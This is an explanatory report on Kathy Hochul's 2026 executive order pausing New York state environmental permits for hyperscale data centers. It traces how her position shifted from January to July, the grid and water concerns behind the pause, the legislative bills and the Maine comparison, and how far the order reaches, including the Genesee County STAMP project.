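# Kathy Hochul's data center pause and the 2026 New York governor's race

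## The race, the industry and the state agencies involved

In May 2026 Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, told reporters she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium" on large data centers. On July 14 she ordered the first statewide moratorium of its kind in the United States, pausing state environmental permits for the largest facilities for up to a year. By October she had made the pause a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, while her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, said she had failed to prepare for the industry. A week before the vote, Campbell (2026) traced her change of position in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. She won on November 3, and Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim (2026) called the victory easy in *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*.

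### The candidates

Hochul, 68, was lieutenant governor when Andrew Cuomo resigned in 2021. She succeeded him and won her first full term the next year, according to Observer Today's *Hochul wins re-election as state governor, AP declares* (2026). She won that race by about six points, a thin margin for a Democrat in New York. Blakeman, 71, is the elected executive of Nassau County, in the Long Island suburbs just east of New York City. President Donald Trump endorsed him and held a rally for him in Syracuse in October. No Republican had won a statewide race in New York since Governor George Pataki in 2002.

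Polls in early autumn gave Hochul leads of 9 to 19 points, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Kathy Hochul, Bruce Blakeman spar over immigration, cost of living* on the night of the candidates' October 13 debate. In the debate, Hochul brought up Blakeman's support for Trump at least ten times, in a state where most voters have a low opinion of the president. Blakeman attacked her over immigration and over gas and electric bills, and promised to cut electric bills in half. Both said they would bring down the cost of living. Data centers came into the race mainly as a cost-of-living issue, because they use a great deal of electricity and other customers worry about paying for it.

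### What a data center uses

A data center is a building or site full of computers that store and process data. For years most of that work was websites, email and company records, but AI requires more intensive computation. To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and the trained model needs further computation to answer each user's question. The chips draw much more power than the processors in an ordinary server, and operators pack them closely together so they can exchange data quickly. Hochul presented the pause as a response to this demand for power, which she said threatened to push up electricity bills and drain the state's energy, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

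Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Many data centers do so by evaporating water. Others circulate liquid in a closed loop and cool it with fans or chillers, which uses less water but more electricity. An operator beside a lake or river can also draw in cold water and return it warmer. *Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers’ effects* (2026) reported that the Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association, a group in the Finger Lakes region of upstate New York, asked regulators in October to study the effects of data centers on water supplies, lake temperatures and aquatic life.

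The industry measures a data center's size by the electric power it draws, in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Hochul's order covers what the state calls hyperscale data centers, those that use or can use 50 MW or more. Campbell equates 50 MW with the use of more than 45,000 homes. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per home, averaged over day and night; 50 MW would serve far fewer homes on a hot afternoon with air conditioners running. *New York’s First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*, a note by the law firm Cuddy & Feder, gives 150,000 square feet, or between two and three football fields, as the usual minimum floor space for a facility of this size.

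### Twelve gigawatts of requests

A developer who wants to connect a very large electricity user to the grid applies to the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), the nonprofit that runs the state's high-voltage grid and wholesale power market. These applications form the interconnection queue. Hochul's executive order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the queue as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of which entered in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

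The figures given for data centers may include other kinds of projects. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) put the whole queue of large users at 51 projects and 12,670 MW on May 1, including semiconductor plants, hydrogen production and other industry. NYISO's market monitoring unit (MMU), which independently reviews the operator's markets, also gives a figure of over 8 GW for 2025, but for applications of every kind. Unless data centers make up almost the entire queue, the order's 12 GW includes some factories.

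Twelve gigawatts would add nearly two-fifths to New York's forecast peak demand for summer 2026. NYISO's *New York Electric Grid Faces Narrow Reliability Margin Heading into Summer* (2026) forecast a peak of 31,578 MW, compared with the record of 33,956 MW set in July 2013. NYISO (2026) defines peak demand as the average total demand over a one-hour period. Planners compare such figures with peak demand because the grid has to be able to serve the busiest hour of the year.

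The grid had little spare capacity for new data centers. NYISO expected to have 34,615 MW of resources available in the summer and must hold 2,620 MW in reserve. Meeting the forecast peak demand would leave 417 MW, the smallest margin in recent history. Nine data centers at the 50 MW threshold would use it up. If a heat wave averaged 95 degrees for three days or more, NYISO expected to fall 1,679 MW short even without those data centers, and to rely on emergency measures.

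Developers will not build everything in the queue. RPA's *Reviewing NYISO’s Power Trends Report*, from the Regional Plan Association, a nonprofit that studies the New York City region, notes that developers around the country hedge by entering the same project in several places, which creates "ghost load", or demand that exists only on paper. Other projects fail to get permits or financing. Of the 51 projects in the queue on May 1, one was under construction. NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) found that only about 500 MW of large users had entered service in New York in the past decade, most of it cryptocurrency mining. That record mostly predates the rush of AI projects, so it is a weak guide to the next ten years. Even so, NYISO's own forecasters expect at most about 2,880 MW of the queue's 12,670 MW, less than a quarter, to be on the system by 2040.

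Even a quarter of the queue would add a lot of demand. NYISO MMU warns that developers can finish some large projects faster than anyone can build the power plants to supply them, and most applicants have said they do not plan to generate power on site or cut their use at peak hours. Two weeks after the election, NYISO projected the first statewide shortage of power resources, about 225 MW in 2033 and 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). The projection counts about 1,700 MW of planned data centers, 1,000 MW of new industry and the retirement of 1,471 MW of generation, according to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted news article *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033* (2026). If all the new data centers cut their use at peak times, the 2036 shortage would shrink to 850 MW. On those figures, data centers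 account for a good part of the shortage, and aging power plants and other new demand account for much of the rest.

### Who decides what

In New York, several bodies each review a different part of a proposed data center, and no single one approves or rejects the whole project.

A data center project usually goes to the town first. The town's zoning law determines what kind of building can go where, and a local board reviews the site plan, including layout, traffic and noise at the property line. A town can turn a project down or adopt its own moratorium. The law firm Linklaters counted more than 100 local moratoriums across the country by the time of Hochul's order. The order does not affect local permits, so town boards can keep approving data centers during the pause.

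The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues the state's environmental permits. Depending on the site, a data center may need them to withdraw large amounts of water, discharge wastewater, disturb wetlands or run banks of diesel backup generators. The governor appoints the head of DEC, so Hochul could stop these permits by executive order, without a vote of the Legislature. Even with a town's approval, a developer cannot go ahead without the DEC permits the project needs.

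The Public Service Commission (PSC), supported by its staff at the Department of Public Service (DPS), sets the rates that utilities may charge for electricity. Its decisions affect every household and business that pays a utility bill. A utility that builds new lines and substations normally recovers the cost through its rates. If it builds them for a data center that never opens, or that closes after a few years, the remaining customers may have to cover the rest of the cost. Thompson Hine, another law firm, writes in *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* that the order's lasting importance lies in the question of whether the public or the developers should pay for expansion for AI. The PSC had already opened a proceeding on how large users connect to the grid.

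NYISO studies how a large new user would affect the high-voltage grid, but it does not approve, site or develop the projects. Its study does not create a binding requirement for upgrades. The developer then negotiates a connection agreement with the utility that owns the local lines, and NYISO is not a party to it. NYISO MMU calls the operator's role "largely informational" and finds that NYISO has no formal process for telling state and local authorities that a new project would undermine reliability. A town board could therefore approve a site without being told that the grid would struggle to supply it.

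NYISO also lacks information, since it has to plan for projects without knowing which ones will be built. It risks a shortage later if it leaves out the doubtful ones, but if it counts them, it may buy power resources for data centers that are never built, and ratepayers bear the cost.

### Environmental review

New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA) requires state and local agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. If the project could cause significant harm, the agency needs an environmental impact statement, a study that describes the likely effects, the alternatives and ways to reduce the damage. The public can comment on a draft before the agency completes the study and issues written findings explaining how it weighed the evidence.

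An environmental impact statement usually covers one project at one site. A generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) covers a whole class of projects before agencies review them individually. This is useful for data centers because some of their effects only show up in the aggregate. The grid or a watershed may be able to support one 50 MW facility but not ten, and ten separate reviews could each miss that. A generic study can also settle common questions once, so that later reviews can focus on the particular site, but it can provide little information about a particular lake or neighborhood.

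Under Hochul's order, the Department of Environmental Conservation must hold the affected applications until the Department of Public Service submits a final generic environmental impact statement and its findings. According to DLA Piper, the study must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise, and disproportionate effects on disadvantaged communities.

That arrangement puts the utility regulator's staff in charge of a study largely about water, air and noise. On September 17, the PSC issued a draft scope, which outlines what the study will examine, as part of its proceeding on connecting large users to the grid. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) listed water supplies, air quality, noise and public health among the topics. Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for more time to comment and for hearings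 around the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026).

The day after the election, 24 groups, including the environmental law organization Earthjustice, told the PSC that the draft outline for the study was too narrow. According to Earthjustice's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), the study as drafted would examine the effects of changing the connection rules and could miss much of what the data centers themselves do. A topic can appear in the outline and still get only the attention that a study of connection rules requires. The groups also argued that air pollution, water use and noise fall within DEC's expertise and outside the PSC's remit, and they asked the PSC to give DEC and the Department of Health defined roles in the review.

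## How Hochul went from resisting a pause to ordering one

### January: pay more or bring your own power

At the start of 2026, Hochul wanted data centers to come to New York and pay more for their electricity. *Hochul targets data centers over cost concerns* (French, 2026) reports that in her State of the State address on January 13, she called them "vital for an innovative future" but said they "guzzle up tremendous amounts of energy" and leave ratepayers with the bill. Under her plan, large power users that brought few jobs or other benefits to the state would have to generate their own electricity or pay more for power from the grid. Bloomberg Government's *New York Tells Data Centers They Must Pay More for Power* (2026) reported the same day that the state still hoped to attract data centers.

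This was fairly safe politically. Trump and Democrats in California supported the same approach, and New York had not yet seen much large-scale data center construction. The early doubts were about the details. In New York Focus' *On Energy and Climate, Hochul Goes Nuclear* (2026), Liz Moran of Earthjustice asked whether Hochul would make data centers supply their own clean power.

On February 12 the PSC opened a proceeding to turn the plan into rules. Its chair, Rory Christian, promised businesses "greater certainty and predictability" and said they would pay their fair share of the costs, according to *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026). The plan did not delay any permits.

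### The first bill

More than 50 groups called for a moratorium on data center permits in December 2025, according to W.Media's *New York lawmakers propose temporary moratorium on data centers* (2026). On February 6, Senator Krueger and Assemblymember Kelles, both Democrats, introduced S9144, a bill to impose one, with Senator Kristen Gonzalez of Queens as a cosponsor. The national advocacy group Food & Water Watch, which had proposed a three-year pause, promoted the bill in *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026).

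The moratorium would have lasted more than three years, although press reports described it as a three-year moratorium. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026) would have barred DEC from issuing its final regulations until at least three years after the law took effect. The PSC would have had to wait about as long to issue its own orders on electricity costs. Permits could have resumed only 90 days after both agencies finished. The bill set no deadline for either agency, so a delay at either one would have extended the moratorium.

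The bill would have barred the state and local governments from issuing new permits "of any kind" for data centers able to use 20 MW or more, even in towns that wanted them. The ban would also have covered pending applications.

### May: "a local decision"

Opposition grew over the spring in the towns, mostly upstate, where developers wanted to build. On May 7 more than 350 people came to a town board meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, to oppose a 300 MW data center on a 120-acre site, and the board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) describes similar disputes around the state. Near Massena, on the Canadian border, a developer proposed a 635 MW complex with 316 diesel generators. In Tonawanda, outside Buffalo, hundreds of residents attended a meeting on June 3 about a 300 MW project on the site of a former coke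 plant, and some asked for a statewide moratorium. Their assemblymember, Bill Conrad, then said he would cosponsor one.

Some upstate governments did not want the state to step in. St. Lawrence County, which includes Massena, considered a moratorium on June 1 but instead passed a resolution affirming that siting was a local matter, and urged its towns to consider their own moratoriums. In Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester, the economic development agency was recruiting a 500 MW data center for its manufacturing park. The agency's president, Mark Masse, called the push for a state moratorium an attempt to "thwart home rule" (King, 2026, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*).

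Hochul's position in May was close to Masse's. She told reporters that she was not talking about a flat-out moratorium and did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry, Campbell reported. She wanted towns that accepted a data center to get something in return. On May 28, two weeks after supporters of a moratorium rallied at the Capitol in Albany, she said that siting was "a local decision for municipalities" and not necessarily a matter for the whole state. She said in the same answer that she was looking at it "intensely", according to French (2026), in *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium*.

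### June 4: the Legislature passes a one-year moratorium

Legislative leaders introduced a new bill late on June 1, in the last week of the session. It combined a one-year moratorium with lasting rules on energy, water and benefits for host towns. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie, a Bronx Democrat, told reporters the next day that "we intend to pass it", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026). His support mattered because the speaker largely controls which bills reach a vote in the Assembly. He called the bill a compromise with advocates who had sought a three-year pause. Food & Water Watch was still asking for the longer pause on June 1, in its *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

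Kelles, who had sponsored the longer version, said that with days left in the session, leaders assembled the pieces they "felt needed to be in place" before the next one, according to Newsday (2026). She said lawmakers could not go home without acting, given the number of proposals. Heastie did not know whether Hochul would agree, but he said of her office, "They know that we're doing this."

Construction unions began lobbying against the bill within hours. Gary LaBarbera, whose Building and Construction Trades Council represents 200,000 workers in the state, welcomed the bill's labor standards but opposed the moratorium. The unions often ally with Democrats, so Hochul had a political reason to veto the bill as well as a reason to sign it.

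Hochul softened her position before the vote. On June 3, six days after calling data center siting a local decision, she said she would consider the one-year moratorium knowing that "the status quo can't continue". She did not commit to signing it.

On June 4 the Assembly passed the bill 102 to 39 and the Senate passed it 44 to 16, largely along party lines. Newsday reported that Republicans accused Democrats of taking control away from local governments and warned that other states were recruiting the jobs New York was turning down. Senator Rachel May, a Syracuse Democrat, answered that the projects presented local boards with questions "beyond their normal capacity." The public was less divided by party than the lawmakers. A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed data center construction in their area, including more than 60 percent of Republicans,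 according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. On Long Island, the Republican supervisor of Brookhaven was considering a moratorium for his town and asked state lawmakers for a regional approach.

### June and July: from the bill to the order

Hochul had until the end of the year to sign the bill, veto it or ask for changes. Campaigners wanted her to sign it at once, and Food & Water Watch demanded this on the day it passed (*NY Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). By the end of June her administration was considering an executive order instead, as Politico reported at the time (Reisman, 2026, *Hochul to approve nation’s first state-level data center pause*).

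On July 7 New Jersey's Democratic governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed three laws meant to hold down electricity bills. The first creates a separate class of utility customer for data centers, with rates that make them pay for their own energy and the grid equipment they need. It also requires them to cut their power use before households do when the grid is strained. The second ends a bonus that utilities earned for belonging to the regional grid organization, and the third requires state approval for some transmission projects that utilities could previously build without it. Sherrill's office said that these laws and her other measures would save ratepayers more than $1 billion a year.

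Three days later, Earthjustice used the laws to criticize Hochul. In a press release headed "Be Like Mikie!", it said Hochul had talked about protecting New Yorkers since January but "has not yet taken real action", according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). The comparison was a little awkward, because Earthjustice was asking Hochul for a moratorium and New Jersey had not passed one. New Jersey's data center law was close to what Hochul had proposed in January, but Sherrill had already signed it, while Hochul's proceeding was still under way.

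Hochul signed her order in Brooklyn on July 14, with Gonzalez beside her. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, her staff said she had not waited for the bill because it was "complicated" and would take time to work through with lawmakers, while an order was the "fastest way" to act. They did not rule out her signing the bill later. WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Heastie, based on his exchanges with her, did not think she meant to veto it. In Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), Gonzalez said she was "really supportive" and had worked with the governor's office on the order.

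### Her reasons and the political explanation

Hochul said the state had 30 pending applications and that the scale of the projects had helped convince her to "step back and let the state take control". In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Kathy Hochul Issues Statewide Moratoriums for Data Centers*, she stressed how much power a single 50 MW project would draw. At the signing, she said hyperscale data centers threatened "to outpace our grid's capacity" and raised costs for local ratepayers, according to *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers* (Leib, 2026). The pause would give the state up to a year to write rules.

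Counts of the projects vary. Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, cited NYISO data for "at least 30" large data centers in the works, according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). Inside Climate News counted 39 pending applications and four hyperscale data centers already operating. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that applications from large electricity users of all kinds rose from six projects and 1,045 MW in 2022 to 48 projects and about 12,000 MW at the end of 2025.

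But nearly all of that growth came before Hochul's January speech. The queue grew by only about 5 percent between December and May 1. Her order relies on figures from May, when she was still resisting a moratorium. The size of the queue is a good reason to want a pause, but it does little to explain why she wanted one in July and not in May. She may have recognized the scale late, as her own account suggests.

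Her argument about time fits the dates somewhat better. The PSC had started work on its rules in February and had not finished by July. Masse said on June 3 that the Genesee County data center could have "shovels in the ground in a matter of weeks" if local governments approved it. That project alone would use 500 MW, ten times the order's threshold, and construction could have begun before the new rules existed. But the rules were also unfinished in May, and almost none of the large projects in the queue were under construction. New York was also a small market. At the end of 2025, New York and New Jersey together had 657 MW of data centers in operation, against 11,275 MW in Virginia, according to figures from the real estate company Cushman & Wakefield cited by Inside Climate News.

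Politics explains the timing more easily. Hochul signed the order 16 weeks before the election, and the pause was likely to run past it. Bloomberg Government reported in early June that Democrats acknowledged they needed to address voters' concerns about data centers before November. Campbell wrote that Hochul changed her position after the public soured on the industry.

The biggest change between late May and mid-July was that the Legislature passed a bill. Before June 4, Hochul could decline to take a position on a proposal that might never reach her. Afterward, she had to act on it by the end of the year. Vetoing it before the election would have put her publicly against a moratorium, while signing it would have meant accepting the wider version that the building trades had tried to defeat. The order let her offer voters a pause before November and leave the bill for later. This account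 is an inference from the dates, which fit equally well with her staff's explanation that an order was faster.

An election motive does not explain everything Hochul did. The order angered unions and business groups, and it was narrower than the bill campaigners wanted. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a nonprofit, called it "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents". Hochul also kept much of her earlier position. She still wanted data centers to bring their own power or pay a premium, as she had in January. She still said they should go only "in places that want them", which is close to her remark in May about local decisions. But she was now willing to hold up state permits while her agencies wrote the rules.

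Nobody outside Hochul's office can say how much each consideration influenced her, because the public evidence is limited to her statements, her staff's explanations and the order of events. Concern about either the grid or votes could have led her to sign the same order on the same day. The two concerns also overlapped, since higher electric bills are both a policy problem and a reason to vote against an incumbent. New Jersey's example may have hurried the decision but did not start it, because Hochul's administration was weighing an order before Sherrill signed her laws.

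### Was it the first in the nation?

Maine's Legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. It passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24.

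In her veto letter, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had once provided an estimated 22 percent of the town's tax base, and the data center was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones.

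On April 29 the Maine House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the 92 votes needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). Mills then set up a 15-member advisory council by executive order, with a report due by January 29, 2027, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. Mills had favored a moratorium but gave it up for one project with local support. Hochul did nearly the opposite. She had resisted a moratorium, then ordered a pause that her staff expected to affect the Genesee County project if it still needed discretionary DEC permits.

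In February, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted six states with moratorium proposals, according to *VT Data Center Overview* (McWard, 2026). By July 1 the count had reached 15, but no statewide ban or moratorium had taken effect, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). Accounts differ on whether the 15 include New York. Campbell writes of at least 15 other states, while the North Dakota Legislature (2026) gives 15 as the total.

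In June, the Rockefeller Institute listed 14 states with moratorium bills, including New York and Maine. In the other 12, the bills had not advanced past introduction. Virginia's bill would have covered data centers as small as 1 MW, while South Dakota's started at 50 MW, like Hochul's order, and bills in four states started at 100 MW. Oklahoma's moratorium would have lasted until November 2029. Some states used the word "moratorium" for other policies. Arizona adopted a three-year moratorium in June on new sales tax breaks for data centers, but developers could still build there.

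Hochul's claim is therefore true if it means that New York's was the first statewide moratorium on data center permits to take effect. Another state's legislature had voted for one earlier, and New York's came from an executive order while the Legislature's own version still awaited her decision. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) noted in late July that moratoriums had made the most headway with local governments.

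In *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) found in August that most local pauses give officials time to write development standards and few are outright bans. Hochul's pause is similar in that respect. But a town's moratorium typically holds up local approvals, not state permits, and applies only within the town, so a developer can try the next one. Kate Boicourt, the New York director of the Environmental Defense Fund, made a similar point in favor of statewide standards, saying that when each municipality has its own rules, a project barred in one place may be allowed in another. The local and state pauses also have separate end dates. Lysander's six-month moratorium was due to end in early November 2026, but the state could withhold environmental permits for the 300 MW project there until July 2027.

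## What the executive order stops, and which projects it reaches

Hochul told DEC to set aside certain applications for environmental permits. A developer who needs no such permit, or already has them all, can still build. The order is therefore narrower than Izaguirre (2026) reported for the Associated Press on the day she signed it. That article, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, said the state had "blocked the construction of any new large data centers" for up to a year. Whether the pause applies to a project depends on its size and purpose, which state permits it needs, and how far DEC had got with the applications by July 14.

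### Size and purpose

The pause applies to building or expanding a data center that uses or could use at least 50 MW. It covers an 80 MW site even if the operator promises to run it at half power. The definition also includes a "group of facilities located on the same site or contiguous sites", according to ISOC LIVE's section-by-section summary in *New York State E.O. 62*. Five 40 MW buildings on one property therefore count as a single 200 MW data center. Two 40 MW data centers in different towns are not covered, even if one company owns both and they draw on the same power lines.

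The 50 MW cutoff gives developers a reason to stay just under it. *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), by the law firm Davis Polk, advises clients in the early stages of a project to consider whether they could bring it below 50 MW. That is hardly an option for the biggest AI projects, such as the proposed sites in Lysander, Massena and Tonawanda, which would each use 300 MW or more.

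The pause exempts data centers above the cutoff if they are used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order's examples include quantum computing and biomedical research, academic research at accredited New York colleges, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium that Hochul launched in the state budget for fiscal 2025.

Whether a facility is exempt depends on its main use, regardless of who owns it or where it is. A semiconductor plant with a large server hall would be exempt as a factory, but a data center in a manufacturing park would still count as a data center. A company that trains AI models and calls the work research would be a harder case. None of the examples resembles a commercial AI laboratory, but the list is not complete, so DEC may have to decide whether one qualifies if a developer raises the question.

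### Discretionary permits and routine ones

The pause applies only to discretionary permits, which DEC officials may refuse or attach conditions to after weighing the evidence. Officials must grant a ministerial approval if the applicant meets fixed requirements. Developers can still get ministerial approvals such as registrations and coverage under the existing general permits of the state's water pollution program, according to Davis Polk. A general permit sets standard conditions for a whole class of activity, such as runoff from construction sites, and a developer who signs up to them does not need an individual permit.

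*Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the pause may cover. A project that avoids wetlands, uses town water and has a standard stormwater plan might need none of these, except possibly an air permit for its backup generators. If the generators could emit too much for a simple registration, the developer needs a discretionary air permit, and the pause applies. Few projects of 50 MW or more are likely to avoid every discretionary permit, though a developer might manage it by designing the site to do so.

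### Complete and incomplete applications

Even a large commercial project that needs a discretionary permit is exempt from the pause if DEC declared its application complete before July 14. An application is complete when it gives DEC's staff what they need to review it. DEC will still decide whether to grant or refuse these permits, but it must hold other applications for such projects, including any that developers file during the pause.

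Under New York's rules, an application is not complete until the agency leading the environmental review has either found that the project needs no environmental impact statement or accepted a draft of one. A long dispute over the review can therefore leave even a developer that applied early with an incomplete application on July 14.

DLA Piper points out that the order, unlike the Legislature's bill, does not exempt projects on which construction has already begun. A developer with a half-finished data center who still needs a discretionary permit may have to wait for it.

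It is less clear whether the order covers permit renewals. In *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a note for the law firm Anderson Kill, Kosek and Lee (2026) argue that the text does not cover renewals of permits that DEC has already granted for projects under construction. But they warn that DEC may read the order more broadly, and advise owners to ask the agency.

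Kosek and Lee also point to a clause that makes the pause harder to evade. Before DEC declares any application complete, it may require the applicant to state in writing whether the project involves a data center. Many environmental permits are for filling a wetland, building a water intake or installing generators, and the application need not describe the building this work will serve. Without the clause, a developer could apply for site work at an industrial park and name the tenant later.

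### Why towns can keep approving projects

The order does not stop local permits. Town boards get their zoning powers from state law and, unlike DEC, do not answer to Hochul. A project that needs no discretionary DEC permit can therefore go ahead once the town approves it. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) states that projects going ahead solely through local approvals "are not affected".

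The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reads the order more broadly in *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, saying it temporarily bars environmental reviews of individual data centers while DPS prepares the statewide study. That is a fair description of reviews that DEC leads, since DEC has to put the underlying applications aside. But the order's hold applies to applications before DEC, and in many cases a town or a county development agency leads the review. A local agency seems free to finish its own review.

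Davis Wright Tremaine says the order is "not a blanket prohibition" on new data centers, so the Associated Press account overstated the order's legal scope. But the account came close to describing the practical effect on a developer who had not yet applied for a wetlands or air permit.

### When the pause ends

Hochul's office said it was pausing permits "for up to one year". According to its press release, published in Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026), the GEIS would take up to a year and the state would lift the moratorium once it had finalized its standards.

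The order has no end date. The pause lasts until DPS submits the final GEIS and its findings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* and Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*

Lawyers disagree about whether DPS has a deadline. Kosek and Lee write that it must submit the final statement within 12 months, while Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline for the study. The ISOC LIVE summary supports Davis Wright Tremaine's reading, because the only 12-month deadline it lists is for a separate DEC report on water withdrawals. The disagreement matters less because Kosek and Lee also say that the pause ends with DPS's findings and that the one-year figure "is a target". Davis Polk told clients with incomplete applications to expect an indefinite hold.

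If the study is late, the pause continues automatically. Cuddy & Feder warned that generic reviews can run long, with no set deadline for the findings, and that an "open-ended moratorium" would hold back investment. But Assemblymember Kelles wrote in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that she was "encouraged" that the pause would stay in place until the state had completed its review.

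Hochul could end the pause sooner by amending or withdrawing the order, or a developer could challenge it in court. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several unsettled questions, including whether a governor may suspend permit processing by executive action and whether the order creates new requirements without the formal process for making rules. Developers who had already received approvals or spent heavily might argue they have vested rights, a legal claim to finish a project under the old rules. A long delay would probably help such a challenge, because the state would find it harder to defend the hold as temporary.

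The study could also be finished before the new rules are ready. The pause ends when DPS files its findings, even if the PSC has not decided who pays for grid upgrades and DEC has not changed its water rules. That does not quite match the governor's press release, which puts finished standards before new projects. DPS could avoid the mismatch by withholding its findings until the PSC has acted, but the order does not require this.

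The pause lasts as long as the study, so each topic that environmental groups persuade DPS to add is likely to lengthen it. Developers who want permits soon have reason to prefer a short, narrow study, but such a study would leave more questions for the later reviews of their own sites and would be easier for opponents to challenge in court.

### The study so far

The order lists topics for the GEIS ranging from energy demand to noise. Kosek and Lee describe a narrower task, "not a general inquiry into data centers" but an examination of how they connect to the distribution network. According to ISOC LIVE's summary, DPS must examine those connections through its existing proceeding on large electricity users and also prepare a GEIS on the construction and operation of data centers. On that reading, the complaint 24 groups made in November about the draft outline had merit.

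The order and the connection proceeding set other deadlines besides. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, has one of them.

| Due | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2026 (60 days) | Empire State Development | Publish the Community Investment Framework, guidance for host towns |
| September 12, 2026 (60 days) | DPS | Form a working group on connecting data centers to the grid |
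| October 12, 2026 (90 days) | DPS | Report to the PSC on how owners of transmission lines study the effects of large users |
| December 31, 2026 | DPS | Hold a technical conference on large users |
| February 12, 2027 | DPS | Publish a white paper with a comprehensive proposal on connecting them |
| July 14, 2027 (12 months) | DEC | Report on whether the state's water withdrawal rules need changes |
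| No date | DPS | Submit the final GEIS and findings, which ends the pause |

The order sets a deadline for every task except the one that ends the pause. Most of the other tasks deal with electricity. The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must help the Department of Public Service with the generic environmental impact statement, but DEC's own report covers only water withdrawals, and the pause could end before DEC delivers that report.

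The draft outline for the study came out about nine weeks after the order. On October 6 Hochul said the state was still developing its rules on water use, electricity demand and costs to customers, according to *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* (2026). The environmental groups were still disputing the outline on November 4.

That left DPS a little over eight months to meet the governor's estimate of a year. In that time it would have to settle the outline, draft the study, take comments, hold a public hearing, revise the study and issue findings. State rules require at least 30 days for comment on a draft and at least 10 days between the final statement and the findings, so the mandatory waiting periods take up little of the time. The research will take longer, because DPS has to study air, water and noise across a state where the proposed sites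 range from the Finger Lakes to the Canadian border. DPS could finish by July 2027, but there is little room for delay.

The pause was still in force on December 2, when Senator Gonzalez spoke at a rally about the state's data center rules. In *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, Dalban (2026) reported that environmental advocates and many upstate residents wanted Hochul to sign the Legislature's stricter bill.

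### Stream's project at STAMP

The largest test of the pause is in Genesee County. Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500 MW, 2.2-million-square-foot data center at the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a 1,243-acre industrial site in the town of Alabama. Orleans Hub puts the cost at $19 billion. The park borders the reservation of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, a federally recognized Native American nation. The Nation's concerns include constant noise, air pollution from backup generators and stormwater runoff into its streams, according to Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026).

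The Genesee County Economic Development Center, the county agency behind the park, approved an earlier version of the project. The Nation and the Sierra Club sued in July 2025, arguing that the agency's environmental review was inadequate. The agency withdrew its approvals that September, and the plaintiffs dropped the case but kept the right to sue again. Stream then proposed a larger complex. Investigative Post reported that it was 60 percent larger than the first, while the Nation describes it as more than twice the size.

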